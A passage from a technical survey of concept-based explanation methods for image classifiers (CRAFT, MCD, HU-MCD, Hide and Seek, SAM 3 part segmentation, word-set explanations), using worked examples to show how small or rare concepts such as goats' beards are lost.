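If 20 of 1,000 crops from goat photographs contain a beard of strength 1, leaving out the beard adds ½ × 20 × 1² = 10 to the error. Grass appears in 400 crops and already has a factor, but that factor leaves an error of strength 0.3 in each of them because long grass differs from short grass. A second grass factor could reduce the error by up to ½ × 400 × 0.3² = 18, so the factorisation would add one before it added a beard factor. This holds even if the class score depends on beards and not on grass, because the error measures only how well the factors rebuild the layer's values.

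Averaging the feature maps also weakens small features. If a paw fills a tenth of a crop, its strength falls to about a tenth, and its contribution to the squared error to about a hundredth. A tighter crop enlarges the paw and reverses some of this loss, which may be why CRAFT can find small parts when they are common. In their appendix, Fel and colleagues describe CRAFT's concepts for the English springer, a breed of spaniel, as eyes, nose and fluffy ears.

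CRAFT has a second step that could help with rare concepts. When a concept is hard to interpret, a researcher can take the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of it and factorise them again at an earlier layer. Suppose the beard is part of a broad "head" concept, and 15 of the 20 bearded crops are among the 100 with the most "head". The beard's share of the crops rises from 2 percent to 15 percent, so it is more likely to get its own factor. But the researcher first has to decide that "head" needs splitting, and has little reason to do so when the crops clearly show goats' heads.

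The second step seems to make concepts more coherent. When asked to find an intruder among five crops, people without machine learning expertise succeeded 61 percent of the time with the original concepts and 67 percent with the finer ones. Experts improved from 70 to 75 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither result shows whether the finer concepts included rare ones.

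CRAFT also measures importance better than TCAV does. It multiplies the amount of each concept by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output involves that concept. This share, called the total Sobol index, includes interactions between concepts. In the bird example of the previous section, covering the tail mattered only when the chest was covered too. The tail's total Sobol index would be above zero, provided that CRAFT had a factor for the tail.

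In a larger study, Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict what a classifier would answer. Averaged over three sessions, these were the results:

| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 62% | 71% | 94% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 60% | 47% | 52% |

CRAFT helped a lot with the biased classifier. With the foxes, people did worse with either method than with no explanation, and none of the six other explanation methods clearly helped. Perhaps the classifier relied on finer differences than the explanations could show, though the study does not establish this. Fel and colleagues warn that CRAFT needs enough examples of a class to find relevant concepts, so its explanations may suffer when data are scarce.

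### A remainder for what the concepts miss

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) developed a method that shows how much of a class score is left unexplained by the concepts it finds, which neither ACE nor CRAFT does. MCD represents each concept as a subspace formed by several directions in the layer's space of values, so a single concept can include variations such as heads seen from the front and from the side.

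To find the subspaces, MCD takes the last feature maps of many photographs and treats the values at each grid position as one vector. It then applies sparse subspace clustering to the vectors, which approximates each vector from a few others and groups those that help approximate one another. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions within each cluster. The directions at right angles to every concept's subspace make up the remainder.

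If $\phi$ stands for ResNet-50's averaged feature maps and $w$ for the class's weights, MCD splits $\phi$ into a piece $\phi^l$ for each of *n* concepts and a piece $\phi^\perp$ for the remainder. The class score is $\phi\cdot w$ plus a constant, so it splits in the same way:

$$\phi\cdot w=\sum_{l=1}^{n}\phi^{l}\cdot w+\phi^{\perp}\cdot w$$

For example, a goat score of 10 might consist of 5 from the head and horns, 2.5 from the fur, 0.5 from the grass and 2 from the remainder. The reader can see from the remainder that a fifth of the score came from outside the listed concepts. This is a substantial improvement on the explanation of the goat photograph in the first section, which had no row for the beard and no sign that anything was missing. However, the reader still cannot tell whether the missing feature is a beard or a fence.

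MCD also calculates how much of the class's weights the concepts cover:

$$\eta=1-\frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

Here $w^\perp$ is the part of the weights that lies in the remainder, and η is 1 when $w^\perp$ is zero. η is calculated directly from the weights, whereas the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues relies on accuracy over a set of images. A feature in the remainder therefore does not count for less just because few images show it.

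For ImageNet's "beach wagon" class (a kind of car), five concepts gave an η of 0.89 for the original ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a version trained with an improved procedure. The newer version was more accurate on the ten classes that Vielhaben and colleagues tested (84 percent against 80). Yet across those classes, even 30 concepts covered less of the newer version's weights than 3 concepts covered of the original's. The improved training seems to have made the network harder to describe with a few concepts.

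An η of 0.5 is still far above chance. In the newer network, reaching it took an average of 4.8 concepts with about 44 directions each, or roughly 212 of the layer's 2,048 directions. A random subspace of that size would cover only about 10 percent of the weights.

The concept set can be incomplete even when the remainder is small. The remainder contains only what lies at right angles to every concept, so if the vector for a beard lies mostly within the 44 directions of "head", most of the beard's effect will appear under "head". Opposite effects can also cancel out within the remainder, for example if a beard adds 2 to the score and the background subtracts 2. A negative effect from the background is plausible, since in the paper's main example, a police van, the remainder covered mostly background and was the only piece that lowered the score.

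### Outlined segments in place of grid cells

MCD's concept maps are blocky because they follow the coarse grid of the last feature maps, and people find them hard to interpret. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, which keeps MCD's subspaces and remainder but replaces the grid cells with outlined segments.

HU-MCD begins with 400 training photographs of a class. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a predecessor of SAM 3, outlines objects and parts in each photograph without naming them. HU-MCD uses the finest segmentation available but drops every mask that covers less than 1 percent of the image.

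This is the first point at which a small concept can disappear. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a paw of 20 by 20 pixels falls below the limit. The Network Dissection example has nine paws of that size and one close-up, so only the close-up would remain. If enough close-ups remained to form a concept, its examples would all be large paws, although most paws in the classifier's input are small.

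HU-MCD then runs each segment through ResNet-50 with a modified form of layer masking. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that padding in the original version can erase the shape of a closely outlined object, such as a car tyre. HU-MCD therefore passes the whole photograph through the first layer and starts masking only after it. ConEx does almost the reverse, padding only at the first layer.

The change preserves the outline but also includes some of the surroundings. The first layer's filters are 7 pixels wide, so a filter centred on the edge of a segment reaches 3 pixels beyond it. A 3-pixel band around a paw of 22 by 22 pixels covers 300 pixels, more than 60 percent of the paw's area. Around a head of 120 by 120 pixels, the band adds only about 10 percent. A vector for a small part is therefore more likely to include some grass or floor. When a mask covers more than a quarter of the image,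 HU-MCD shrinks it so that a large background does not reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

Next, HU-MCD clusters the segments by the same method as MCD. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph, where ACE and CRAFT used 25. This adapts to the class, but it leaves too few clusters when different photographs show different things. If each visible feature produces one segment, and feature *c* is visible in a share $p_c$ of the photographs, the number of clusters is

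$$K=\sum_c p_c$$

A feature that appears in every photograph adds 1 to *K*, enough for its own cluster, while one that appears in a tenth of the photographs adds only 0.1. Suppose goat photographs have six features that always appear and 20 that each appear in a tenth of the photographs. The average photograph then has 6 + 2 = 8 segments, so HU-MCD makes 8 clusters for 26 features. The rare features have to share clusters with each other or with common ones.

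Even having its own cluster might not help a rare feature much. Principal component analysis cannot find more directions than there are examples, so 20 beard segments yield a subspace of at most 20 dimensions, while the subspaces in MCD's experiments averaged 44.

More clusters would leave more room for rare concepts, and some other methods allow far more. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a few active units out of a very large set. Choi and Lim gave it at least 16 times as many units as the layer had values and trained it on images from all of ImageNet's classes together, so beards on goats, dogs and people could contribute to the same concept. But to describe a single class, *ConceptScope* averages each concept's strength over all the images of that class, so a beard visible in a fifth of the goat photographs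 counts for a fifth of its usual strength.

### What the tests of HU-MCD measured

Grobrügge and colleagues compared their method with ACE and MCD in a study of 41 people. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example images, each group representing a concept from the same class. Participants chose the group they thought the region belonged to and said which groups they could recognise and describe in a word or two.

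| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts that people could recognise | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |

Guessing would score about 20 percent in the first row, and the study excluded anyone who scored lower. HU-MCD's lead is large and statistically significant. Many of MCD's concepts looked alike, so people could often recognise them but not tell them apart. The comparison may be slightly unfair to MCD, because the researchers made it produce at least five concepts for every class, which could have split some concepts into near-duplicates.

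The study used only the ten most influential concepts for each class, with the ten clearest examples of each. It shows that people understand the concepts HU-MCD finds, but it does not test whether HU-MCD misses any, because a missed concept could not appear in a question.

The other test measured how accuracy changed as the researchers removed concepts from 500 photographs, or revealed them in a fully masked image, starting with the most important. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD when concepts were removed. When concepts were revealed, it matched or beat MCD, while ACE stayed close to chance. Following Vielhaben and colleagues, the researchers plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. This makes the comparison fairer, since a method with larger concepts would otherwise seem better for removing more of the picture.

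Two choices in the set-up kept rare concepts out of this test. First, Grobrügge and colleagues used only concepts present in at least 75 percent of the images, so that the averages would be meaningful. If the rule applies class by class, a concept had to appear in at least 38 of the 50 test photographs. The beard in the goat example, visible in one photograph in five, would be excluded. Second, they left out every segment that matched the remainder better than any concept, on the assumption that such segments carry little meaning. This assumption is often reasonable for a background, but a beard without a concept of its own might also match the remainder best, and the test would then never remove it. Vielhaben and colleagues had also left the remainder in place in their own removal test.

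Researchers also dispute whether removal tests measure faithfulness at all. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue that no one knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that networks behave unpredictably on the unnatural inputs this creates. They also note that each method has its own test: ACE paints concepts grey, MCD fills them in from their surroundings, HU-MCD masks them, and CRAFT sets their amounts to zero inside the network.

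Kumar and Ahuja propose predicting all class scores from the concepts and their importance with a simple weighted sum, then comparing the predictions with the network's real output. By this measure, many methods with convincing pictures were not faithful. This criticism weakens the evidence for HU-MCD's importance scores, though HU-MCD's masking probably causes fewer distortions than grey paint. Such a test could also miss a rare concept if it averaged the error over all images, since a large error on a few bearded goats would hardly change the average.

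The remainder could help to find such concepts. HU-MCD calculates the remainder's contribution for each photograph, so a researcher could look at the goat photographs where it is largest. If most of those goats had beards, the researcher could mask the beards and see whether the goat score fell. A person would still have to notice the beards, and the method would fail if "head" already accounted for their effect. But the researcher would have a short list of photographs to examine, and would not need to know in advance what to look for.

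## Masks from a text prompt: Hide and Seek

A researcher testing whether a classifier relies on goats' beards needs a mask of the beard in every photograph. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) generate these masks from a text prompt such as "beard". Their method needs no labelled images and uses only a model's outputs, so it works for many kinds of model. For example, they found that a visible tie shifted 9 of 10 captioning models toward male words.

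Using a text prompt to make masks makes it easy to add a small feature to the concept set. But Hide and Seek divides each concept's average effect by how much the effect varies between images, so any concept visible in only some images gets a low score.

### From a phrase to a score

Hide and Seek uses SigLIP, a model trained to give an image and a matching phrase similar vectors. To test "beard", the method turns phrases such as "a photo of a person with a beard" into a vector, then retrieves the 50 images in a database whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that vector.

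Before the search, it corrects the text vector in two ways. It subtracts the average vector of many unrelated words, because SigLIP places text and images in different regions of the space. It then adjusts all the concept vectors together so that each is at right angles to the others:

$$V^{*}=V\,(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1/2}$$

The columns of *V* are the original concept vectors. The correction keeps "bald" from partly meaning "male", but it also moves closely related concepts away from their original meanings. If the vectors for "beard" and "goatee" had a cosine similarity of 0.8, they would be 37 degrees apart, and the correction would turn each by about 27 degrees. Tokas and colleagues advise against including near-synonyms, such as "dog" and "canine".

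To make the mask, SigLIP divides each retrieved image into square patches and gives each patch a vector. Hide and Seek hides the patches whose similarity to the concept vector exceeds

$$\tau=\mu+1.5\,\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the patches' similarities. If the similarities follow a bell curve, as Tokas and colleagues assume, about 7 percent of the patches pass, whatever the size of the concept. As with the fixed-area masks in HOLMES, a paw that fills 1 percent of the image can make up only a small share of the mask, here at most a seventh.

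The mask would shrink to the paw only if the paw stood out extremely clearly. If the paw filled two of an image's 196 patches and both scored four standard deviations above the average of the rest, about ten other patches would still pass the threshold. Raising the threshold for every concept is not a good solution, because a mask covering 1 percent of the image needs a multiplier of about 2.3, and in the researchers' tests the results became much worse above 1.75.

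The paper's main text describes a separate threshold for each image, but its appendix describes one threshold for all 50 images. A shared threshold would at least allow larger masks in images where the concept is larger.

Hide and Seek then tries seven fillings for the mask: blur, black, white, a neutral average colour, noise, blurred noise, and each pixel's complementary colour. Trying several is a sensible response to the filling artefacts described earlier, since black paint would barely change dark hair. For each image, the method keeps the filling that moves SigLIP's image vector most directly along the concept vector. The classifier plays no part in this choice, so the method does not simply pick the filling that changes the classifier's output most.

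Finally, the classifier processes each image $x_i$ and its masked version $\tilde x_i$. If *M* is the probability of the class, the score for concept *c* over *K* = 50 images is

$$S_c=\frac{1}{s_c}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[M(x_i)-M(\tilde x_i)\big]$$

where $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the 50 differences. Tokas and colleagues tell users to compare the ranks of the concepts and not the scores themselves.

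The method is also fast. On one graphics processor, a full run on photographs of faces took 238 seconds, and only 6 of those depended on the classifier. Users can reuse the masks to test other models.

### What the division does to a rare concept

Suppose that a beard is visible in 10 of the 50 retrieved images. Hiding it lowers the class probability by 0.40 in those ten and has no effect in the others. A common concept lowers the probability by about 0.08 in every image:

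| | Beard | Common concept |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show it | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average drop where it is visible | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Average drop over all 50 images | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Score | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The two concepts have the same average effect, but the common one scores four times as high. The size of the beard's effect does not even matter. If a concept is visible in a share *p* of the images and lowers the probability by *d* in each of them, the average is *pd* and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so *d* cancels out:

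$$S_c=\frac{pd}{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When *p* is one fifth, the score is 0.5 whether hiding the beard lowers the probability by 0.40 or by 0.04. Any further variation between images reduces the score. As long as masking has no average effect in the beardless images, the beard cannot score above 0.5, however much the classifier relies on it.

Tokas and colleagues intend the division to penalize unreliable concepts. They explain that a concept's effects can be noisy when SigLIP's vector for it is poor or when the database contains no examples of it. In their view, such a concept must get a low score because the method cannot measure its influence reliably.

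A concept that Hide and Seek could not measure gets a low score, as does a concept that the classifier ignores. The two appear beside each other in a ranked list, so a reader will naturally take both to be unimportant.

The beard in the example does not have the problem that the penalty is meant to address. The standard error of its average drop is 0.16 divided by the square root of 50, or 0.023, so the average is about 3.5 standard errors above zero, which is good evidence of a real effect by ordinary statistical standards. The drops vary because most of the images have no beard, and the score treats this variation as noise. Reporting the average, the standard deviation and the number of images that show the concept would avoid the confusion.

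The search for similar images protects many rare concepts. The test database of faces had 16,874 images, so a feature visible in only 0.3 percent of them could fill all 50 places if SigLIP found every example. Small databases are a bigger problem. In the earlier collection of 300 photographs, only 20 show a goat's beard, so at least 30 of the 50 retrieved images would lack one, which would limit the score to about 0.82.

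Retrieving fewer images for rare concepts might help. When the researchers retrieved 15 images per concept instead of 50, their main accuracy measure, described below, fell only from 0.615 to 0.603 on faces, but from 0.315 to 0.269 on everyday scenes.

Tokas and colleagues replaced their usual face images with UTKFace, whose photographs are cropped so tightly that hats, necklaces and receding hairlines are often out of view. The same measure fell from 0.615 to 0.463, though other differences between the two collections may have contributed. Hide and Seek doesn't check whether a retrieved image contains the concept. With a separate threshold for each image, it would hide some patches even on a beardless face, probably around the chin.

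### Agreement with reference scores

Tokas and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, and on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. On each, they trained two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt, and a transformer, ViT. For CelebA, they used "attractive" and "male" as the classes and 26 other attributes as concepts. For COCO-Stuff, they used 20 classes and 103 concepts from Broden.

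To get reference scores, Hide and Seek took 100 images showing each concept, blacked out the concept along its outline and averaged the drop in the class probability. It then compared each method's ranking of the concepts with the reference ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

They compared Hide and Seek with TCAV and with three versions of PCBM, a method that trains a bottleneck model to imitate the classifier and reads the concept scores from its weights. The names in brackets are the networks that PCBM used to recognise concepts:

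| Images and classifier | Hide and Seek | TCAV | PCBM (ResNet-18) | PCBM (SigLIP) | PCBM (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | **0.615** | 0.319 | 0.180 | 0.208 | 0.149 |
| CelebA, ViT | **0.507** | 0.213 | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.142 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | **0.421** | 0.192 | 0.258 | 0.291 | 0.201 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | **0.315** | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.163 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff, ViT | **0.342** | 0.085 | 0.018 | 0.211 | 0.199 |
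| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | **0.257** | 0.117 | 0.059 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek came first in every row, with a large lead on faces. Its agreement on COCO-Stuff was still weak, so the rank of any one concept there could easily be wrong.

The results provide little information about small features. CelebA had 38 attributes left after the two used as classes, and Tokas and colleagues do not list the 26 they used or explain how they chose them. The reference masks came from CelebA-HQ, a version of the dataset with outlined regions, so they may have kept only attributes that matched an outline. An attribute such as "young" has no region to mask. But CelebA also labels moustaches, as the list of attributes in *MCM* (2025) shows, and Tokas and colleagues report no separate score for moustaches, beards or any other small facial feature. The closest figure is the 0.615 for ResNet-18, an average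 of 0.702 for "attractive" and 0.528 for "male". Facial hair presumably matters more for "male", where the agreement was lower.

Small features were also missing from the COCO-Stuff test. The researchers checked the Broden concepts that SigLIP recognised worst, found that the example images were mislabelled, and removed 27 of the 170 concepts, including beak, eye, eyebrow and mouth. This was fair to TCAV, which learns from those images. But Hide and Seek needs only the word "beak", and the reference masks did not come from Broden, so the researchers could have tested their own method on beaks.

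The reference scores could also have shown what is lost by dividing by the deviation. They average only over images that contain the concept, so the beard in the example would score 0.40 and the common concept 0.08, which reverses Hide and Seek's order. Tokas and colleagues varied the number of images, the threshold, the prompts and the vision-language model, but they do not report a version without the division.

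### Does masking have an unfair advantage?

Hide and Seek and the reference both hide a concept and measure the change in the output, so any side effects of masking could raise the agreement between them. TCAV instead measures the effect of a tiny step along a concept vector, so it might rank concepts differently even if it described the classifier correctly.

Tokas and colleagues recognised this objection and ran another experiment, without reference masks. They trained 11 classifiers, adding a coloured block to 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the training images. The block was always in the same place and had a different colour for each class. The more often the block appeared, the less a classifier needed real features such as hair or glasses, and the worse it did on images without the block. A good explanation method should therefore give the real concepts lower scores as the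 block becomes more common.

The researchers averaged the size of each method's scores over all the concepts and correlated it with the loss of accuracy. They arranged the signs so that 1 is the ideal result:

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Hide and Seek | **0.85** | **0.82** |

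This is useful evidence that Hide and Seek responds to what a classifier relies on. But it answers only part of the objection, because the average does not depend on which concept gets which score. Swapping the scores for beards and lipstick in every classifier would not have changed the correlation.

### How well programs find parts by name

SAM 3, the segmentation program from the first section, could replace masks that always cover 7 percent of the image with outlines that follow the concept. According to *SAM 3* (2025), its training data had 4 million different concept labels, and it predicts whether a concept is present separately from where it is. It can therefore return no mask for "beard" when a goat has none. SAM 3.1, which Meta released in March 2026, mainly adds faster tracking of several objects at once.

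SAM 3 is much better at whole objects than at parts. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on three collections of outlined parts. The figures are the average IoU over all the requests, multiplied by 100:

| Program | Pascal parts | PartImageNet parts | InstructPart parts | Pascal whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
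| Grounding DINO, then SAM 3 | 13.13 | 31.38 | 33.74 | 79.25 |
| SAM 3 with a text prompt | 33.05 | 53.89 | 71.06 | 85.32 |
| Mehrab and colleagues, smaller model | 38.59 | 56.87 | 75.56 | 87.50 |
| Mehrab and colleagues, larger model | 40.28 | 58.19 | 77.00 | 89.62 |

The Pascal test consisted of about 10,000 requests for parts in 851 images. Its categories, listed in *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025), include the paws of cats and dogs and the tails of several animals, but also larger parts such as the torso of a horse. The average of 33 therefore does not measure how well SAM 3 outlines paws in particular. SAM 3 may well be worse at paws than at torsos.

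Small errors at the edges explain part of the gap between parts and objects, since a mask that extends 3 pixels too far on every side of a 22-pixel paw has an IoU of only 0.62. But a score of 33 is too low for these errors to be the main cause. If a mask and a part have the same area, an IoU of 0.33 means that only about half of the mask shows the part. That would still be much better than a Hide and Seek patch, because a paw that covers 1 percent of the image could fill at most a seventh of the patch.

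Mehrab and colleagues blame the training data, which mostly describe whole objects, so a program asked for the handle of a mug may return the whole mug. Their model first finds the object and then looks for the part inside it. The larger version in the table also examines an enlarged crop of its first answer before giving a final one. It scores about 7 points higher than SAM 3 on Pascal, but parts still score far below objects. Programs built to segment parts are also improving gradually. *PCA-Seg* (2026) reports gains of 2.5 and 3.5 points over an earlier method on the same set of Pascal parts, though it uses a different score.

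Finding the right region seems to be harder for these programs than drawing its outline. When Mehrab and colleagues kept their model's boxes and points but used SAM 3 instead of SAM 2 to draw the masks, the Pascal score rose only from 38.59 to 39.05. *TAG* (2026) found that SAM 3 mostly errs by missing whole objects or confusing them with another category. Correcting the categories without changing the masks raised SAM 3's average IoU on the ADE20K scenes by 47.2 points.

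Text prompts may work especially poorly for names that are rare in everyday language. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) reports that SAM 3 could not produce any mask for "iris" or "sclera" (the white of the eye). On average, SAM 3 did about ten times worse with words than with visual prompts, which mark the target in the image.

A person could therefore click on the beard in each photograph and let the program outline it. Hide and Seek uses 50 images per concept, so 26 concepts would take about 1,300 clicks. Clicking would not help much where a part has no clear edge, such as the base of a tail. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) shows that the original SAM segments the parts of a camel poorly for this reason.

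Weak part detection also affects the reference scores for COCO-Stuff. The masks came from Grounded-SAM, in which Grounding DINO draws a box around each concept and SAM outlines what is inside. Almost the same combination, with SAM 3 in place of SAM, scored only 13.13 on Pascal parts (first row of the table above). Tokas and colleagues chose their settings for Grounding DINO by comparing its boxes with human-drawn ones, but only for whole objects, where the average IoU was 0.67.

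Grounded-SAM also had trouble with thin parts in *Zero-Shot 3D Plant Organ Segmentation with SAM3 and Semantic NeRFs* (2026), which tested it on 150 images of begonias. Its average IoU for the leaves, stem and pot was 0.60, compared with 0.84 for SAM 3. The gap was largest for stems, at 39 points, partly because Grounded-SAM labelled some of them as leaves. Some of Hide and Seek's apparent errors on small or thin concepts in COCO-Stuff may therefore be errors in the reference masks.

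SAM 3's mistakes on the begonias were missing regions, which harm an explanation less than misplaced ones. If a mask meant for the beard covers the throat, a researcher would attribute the throat's effect to the beard, whereas a missing mask only leaves one image out of the average. If SAM 3 found the beard in the ten images that show it and returned nothing for the other 40, a researcher could average over those ten and report the full drop of 0.40. But SAM 3 also returned nothing for irises that were plainly there, so someone would still have to check the images without masks for beards.

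## Concepts without masks: explanations built from a list of words

A method that draws no masks avoids SAM 3's trouble with small parts. CLIP, a model much like the SigLIP of Hide and Seek, gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors. Its vector for "a photo of a beard" can therefore serve as a concept vector without outlines or photographs of beards, and "paw" is no harder to add than "torso". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath et al., 2026) uses such vectors to find the smallest sets of words that preserve or overturn a prediction. But the method can search only a few hundred words, and the rule that selects them disfavors rare concepts. When a word is missing, a correlated one can take its place in the explanation.

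### From a caption to a concept vector

Canizales and colleagues put each word into nearly 70 captions, such as "a close-up photo of a paw" and "a drawing of the paw", and average CLIP's vectors for those captions. As in Hide and Seek, they then subtract an average from each word's vector, here the average over about 13,000 common words. They also subtract the average image vector from each image's vector. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity between the resulting word and image vectors. A negative strength means, roughly, that the image has less of the concept than an average image.

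The classifier has its own internal values, so the method needs a way to translate them. If *z(x)* stands for the classifier's values for image *x* and *e(x)* for CLIP's vector, the researchers choose the matrix *W* and the vector *d* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert W z(x)+d-e(x)\rVert^2$$

over a set of training images *D*, which need no concept labels. A second map, learned the same way, leads back. To erase "paw", the method translates an image's values into CLIP's space, removes the word there, translates the result back and runs the classifier's last layer on it.

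The researchers checked this round trip with concept vectors learned from example images. These are the strengths of two concepts, averaged over a few selected images:

| Classifier | Horns, original | Horns, after the round trip | Horns, after erasing "horns" | Wings, original | Wings, after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
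| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The paper describes these images as showing wings and no horns, but the scores suggest the opposite. The check required only that erasing "horns" lower the horn score. It did in each case, but it left about two-thirds of what the round trip had preserved. If erasing a word does not change a prediction, enough of the concept may remain for the classifier to use.

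VGG19 did worst. More than half of its horn score disappeared before the method erased anything, and a wing score appeared where there had been none. Canizales and colleagues suspect that VGG19's 4,096 values are hard to match with CLIP's 512. A linear map through 512 dimensions can preserve at most 512 dimensions, so it may lose many features that VGG19 uses, possibly including those for paws.

### Which words stay on the list

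Every extra word doubles the number of possible sets, so the list has to be short. The researchers began with about 13,000 of the most frequent words in COCO's captions and kept those that also appear in a dictionary of core word meanings. Where two words had a cosine similarity above 0.9, they dropped the less frequent one. They also dropped words too close to the class names. This left 1,500 words. They ranked these by average absolute strength over the images and kept the top 150 for CLIP, 200 for VGG19 and 300 for ResNet18.

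The ranking favours words that are moderately strong everywhere. If "beard" has a strength of 0.30 in the 20 goat photographs that show one and 0.02 in the other 280, its average is 0.039. A word such as "field", with a strength of 0.08 in every photograph, ranks far above it. "Beard" therefore drops out of the concept set, even though its vector took no effort to make.

To choose the length of the list, the researchers erased all its words at once and counted how often the prediction changed. For CLIP on photographs, erasing 150 words was enough to change the prediction for at least 75 percent of the images with each of three erasure methods. A list ordered by how often the words occur in captions needed 650 words to reach the same threshold.

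In up to a quarter of the images, erasing every word on the list did not change the classifier's prediction. The classifier may have relied on something that no listed word describes, or the erasure may have been incomplete. The researchers left these images out when they computed explanations, which is reasonable because no set of listed words could explain them. However, the paper's figures for image coverage therefore exclude the images on which the list failed.

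### Three ways to erase a word

The first method, Ortho, is the researchers' own. It moves the image's vector *z* as little as possible while setting the strengths of the erased words to zero and leaving those of the other words unchanged. If the columns of *C* are the word vectors and *t* lists the desired strengths, the new vector is

$$r=z-C\,(C^{\mathsf T}C)^{+}(C^{\mathsf T}z-t)$$

where the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also works when some word vectors are combinations of others.

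Erasing a word moves *z* farther when a similar word has to be preserved. If the two word vectors have a cosine similarity of ρ, the distance is the erased word's strength divided by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This equals the strength for unrelated words and 2.3 times the strength at a similarity of 0.9, the limit for the list. Erasing "beard" when "goatee" is also on the list could therefore change a prediction partly because *z* moves so far.

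Ortho also does not change anything that the words do not describe. The 200 words for VGG19 span at most 200 of CLIP's 512 dimensions, so at least 312 dimensions stay the same whichever words the method erases. If the list has no word for the beard, some of the beard's effect may lie in those dimensions and keep supporting the prediction.

SpLiCE, the second method, rebuilds the image's vector as a sum of a few word vectors with positive weights, leaving out the erased words. The rebuilt vector loses any information that the words on the list can't express. For VGG19, rebuilding the vector often changed the prediction before any word was erased, and the researchers stopped using SpLiCE for that network. This suggests that the words, the map or both miss much of the information VGG19's predictions depend on.

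The third method, LEACE, has the strongest guarantee. It finds the smallest transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. This requires knowing which training images show the concept, and the researchers used 500 images. A concept visible in 1 percent of them would appear in about five, so rarity becomes a problem again even though the word vector needed no examples.

### Sets of words that suffice

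HOLMES and ConEx remove one concept at a time, and the bird-tail example showed how a classifier can then fall back on another. Canizales and colleagues look for sets of words instead. Let *F(T)* be the prediction when the method keeps only the words in *T* and erases the rest of the list *C*, and let *k* be the original prediction. An abductive explanation is a set *S* that is enough to preserve it:

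$$F(T)=k\quad\text{for every } T \text{ with } S\subseteq T\subseteq C$$

No smaller set inside *S* may have this property. A contrastive explanation is a set of words whose erasure changes the prediction, while erasing any smaller set inside it does not.

Checking the first definition directly is infeasible, because for a single word on a list of 200, there are 2¹⁹⁹ combinations of the other words to try. The researchers therefore assume monotonicity, meaning that restoring a word never turns the prediction away from *k*. They can then check the definition in one run by keeping *S*, erasing everything else, and seeing whether the prediction is still *k*.

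They tested the assumption by taking common abductive explanations and restoring up to ten random words, one by one. Across eight groups of images, the prediction held in 53 to 99 percent of the checks, including 75 percent for VGG19's cats. The words in these explanations therefore only tend to be sufficient for the prediction, and for some groups the tendency is weak. Contrastive explanations do not depend on the assumption. In a minimal set, every word must be erased to change the prediction, because if erasing only some of them were enough, those words would form a smaller explanation.

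Even with this shortcut, there are too many sets to test them all. One search program tested every set of one or two words. Another ran for 250 rounds and relied on the fact that, under monotonicity, every abductive explanation shares at least one word with every contrastive one. A third tested whether sets found on one image also worked on the others. LEACE was so slow that it produced almost no abductive explanations.

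### Taking "tail" off the list

An explanation is minimal or sufficient only relative to the list of words in use. For example, a hypothetical classifier answers "cat" if an image's strength in the direction "tail" is above 0.5, and uses nothing else. One photograph's vector has length 1 and points exactly in this direction. The word "pet" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "tail".

With both words on the list, Ortho gives the right answer. Erasing "pet" leaves the tail strength at 1, and erasing "tail" reduces it to 0. Now take "tail" off the list. Nothing protects the tail strength any more, so erasing a word with similarity ρ reduces it to

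$$1-\rho^2$$

For "pet", this is 0.36, and the answer changes. The word "pet" is now both sufficient and necessary, although the classifier is the same as before. If the list contains neither word, weaker ones can share the role. Suppose that "sofa" and "collar" each have a similarity of 0.6 with "tail" and are unrelated to each other:

| Words on the list | Smallest sets that suffice | Smallest sets whose erasure changes the answer |
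|---|---|---|
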